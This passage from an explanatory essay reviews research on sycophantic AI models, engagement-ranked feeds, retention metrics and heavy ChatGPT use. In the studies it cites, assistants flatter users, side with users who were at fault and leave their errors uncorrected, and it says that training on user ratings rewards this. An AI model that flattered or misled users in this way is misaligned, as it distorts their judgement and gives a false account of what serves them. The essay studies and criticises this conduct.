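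The imagined disputes give clearer evidence of poor judgement than participants' own conflicts, because outsiders had agreed on who was at fault. A participant who refused to apologise in their own conflict may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so their results can't show whether anyone later regretted the advice. The results do give a reason to distrust the higher ratings, since people can't mark an answer down for flattery they haven't noticed, and participants often described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair". Those who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced.

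Users had similar trouble in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study of novices working on machine-learning problems. Most didn't notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than the other. When the less sycophantic chatbot correctly disagreed with one participant's theory about a faulty model, the participant kept the theory and rated the chatbot as unreliable. Another did worse with the more sycophantic chatbot and blamed their own questions. An assistant trained on ratings like these would learn to leave users' mistakes uncorrected.

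Yet sycophantic advice can be better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who consulted an assistant with people who decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also moved choices away from people's initial leanings, although most of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. The assistant favoured the user's side but raised points the user had overlooked. A more sycophantic version moved choices less, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that agreement entrenches people in their views. Flattery may do more damage in a personal quarrel, where the assistant hears only one side and has few facts to add.

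Waiting longer before asking for a rating may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and the rest had no assistant. The topics were ones where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic assistant consistently felt more understood than users of the neutral one, and the gap grew over time. A company that surveyed users at the end would still have found them more satisfied with the sycophantic assistant.

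Users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed less understanding compared with an assistant that always agreed. The difference is small and came from an exploratory measure, so other researchers should repeat the test before developers rely on the result.

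### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show by their choices, from stated preferences, which they express when asked. Feeds that rank by engagement follow revealed preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. They collected posts from each participant's algorithmic feed and a chronological feed, then asked participants how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

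The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one overall, but not for political posts. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences instead reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more posts from their own side.

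A chronological feed is also easy to improve on. In the study's 2023 preprint, Elon Musk gained the most appearances in the first ten posts under the algorithm, with 1,236 more than in chronological order, and the news agency Reuters lost the most, with 518 fewer. A news agency posts all day, so it appears often in a chronological feed whether or not its followers want that many headlines. Some of the algorithm's advantage may come from showing fewer posts from such accounts.

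People's clicks can contradict their stated wishes because disagreement attracts attention, according to Stanford University's (2026) account of Epstein and colleagues' study of X. Stated preferences are also biased, because it takes no effort to tell a researcher that one wants more serious news. A user who asks for long articles but skips every one may still be well served by a feed of short videos.

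Evidence on retention also counts against the claim that engagement ranking generally fails users. In 2024, Tom Cunningham and colleagues reviewed what platforms have learned from their own experiments and found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps more people on a service. If such feeds left most users worse off, more of them would probably leave. They also found that platforms can raise retention further by adding other signals, such as estimates of an item's quality and surveys about individual items. Engagement therefore seems to be a useful but incomplete measure of what users value.

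A platform can also use behaviour that reflects more lasting interest than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) modelled which saved items people later came back to, and this improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. An earlier attempt by the same team to diversify its recommendations reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%. Clicks and saves are immediate measures, and Pinterest's experience with its own diversity rule is a reason to wait several weeks before treating such a loss as final.

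### Asking users whether they will return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to predict retention by asking people, straight after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Separate groups said whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

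They then predicted whether each person would come back the next day. A model using people's past and current activity was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

"Worth your time" is the closest of the three to satisfaction, but it didn't help predict who came back. One video may be too small a part of anyone's experience to affect whether they return. The question about returning may also have worked because it measures a person's general habits, since someone who opens an app every morning can truthfully say that they will be back. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat retention and satisfaction as the same thing.

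Since the platform can't survey everyone about every video, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability p that a user would give a positive answer. The ranking software then adds a fixed bonus to a video's score if p is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, it subtracts

β · (0.38 − p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.2 loses 0.09 points, and one with p = 0.36 loses only 0.01. Between the two thresholds, the score stays the same, because the estimate is too uncertain to act on.

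In a 14-day A/B test, the new ranking had these effects, with 95% intervals:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (±0.11) |
| "Not interested" responses | −2.6% (±1.3) |

The paper labels the changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but sessions per user is a count, so its change can only be a percentage. That makes the gain about one extra session for every 3,300, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The fall in reported content is much larger. The test is therefore better evidence that a platform can show less objectionable material without losing visits than that the survey question greatly improves retention.

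Two weeks is also too short to establish lasting satisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues refer to long-term satisfaction in the preprint's abstract, but in the published version (2026) they describe the results as "short-horizon retention outcomes". The workshop on long-term evaluation found that ranking changes on social media take much longer than two weeks to have their full effect.

### Why dissatisfied people come back

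Retention is harder to inflate than clicks, because a user has to decide to return. But people also return out of habit, because their work requires it, or because they depend on the product. In the model of impulsive and reflective users described earlier, users decide to visit after reflection, an assumption that fails when they depend on the product.

Suppose 100 people use an assistant. Eighty are satisfied and 20 aren't, and half of the dissatisfied users leave within a month, so retention is 90%. A new version satisfies only 75 people but makes users rely on it more, so only one in five of the dissatisfied users leaves. Retention rises to 95%, although fewer people are satisfied.

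OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it tracks return visits because they indicate that ChatGPT is useful. That is probably true for most people. However, in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 800 million weekly users that would be 1.2 million people, too few to lower an average satisfaction score noticeably. If they visit every day, they improve the retention figures.

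A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that frequent use can harm people's social lives. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They blocked one group's access to AI assistants for 14 days and the other's for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group with the longer break, enough to move a typical person past about 4% of the others. That group also met more people face to face. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an assistant.

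The break from AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked but not how much they got done, and an assistant that saves someone an hour of tedious work may be worth slightly more loneliness. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes those who value it most.

Two weeks after regaining access, people who had taken the longer break reported using AI less than the others did. Some of their earlier use was probably routine, since people who badly missed AI would likely have gone straight back to their old habits. But usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups, so it is unclear whether those who took the longer break had cut down or only believed they had.
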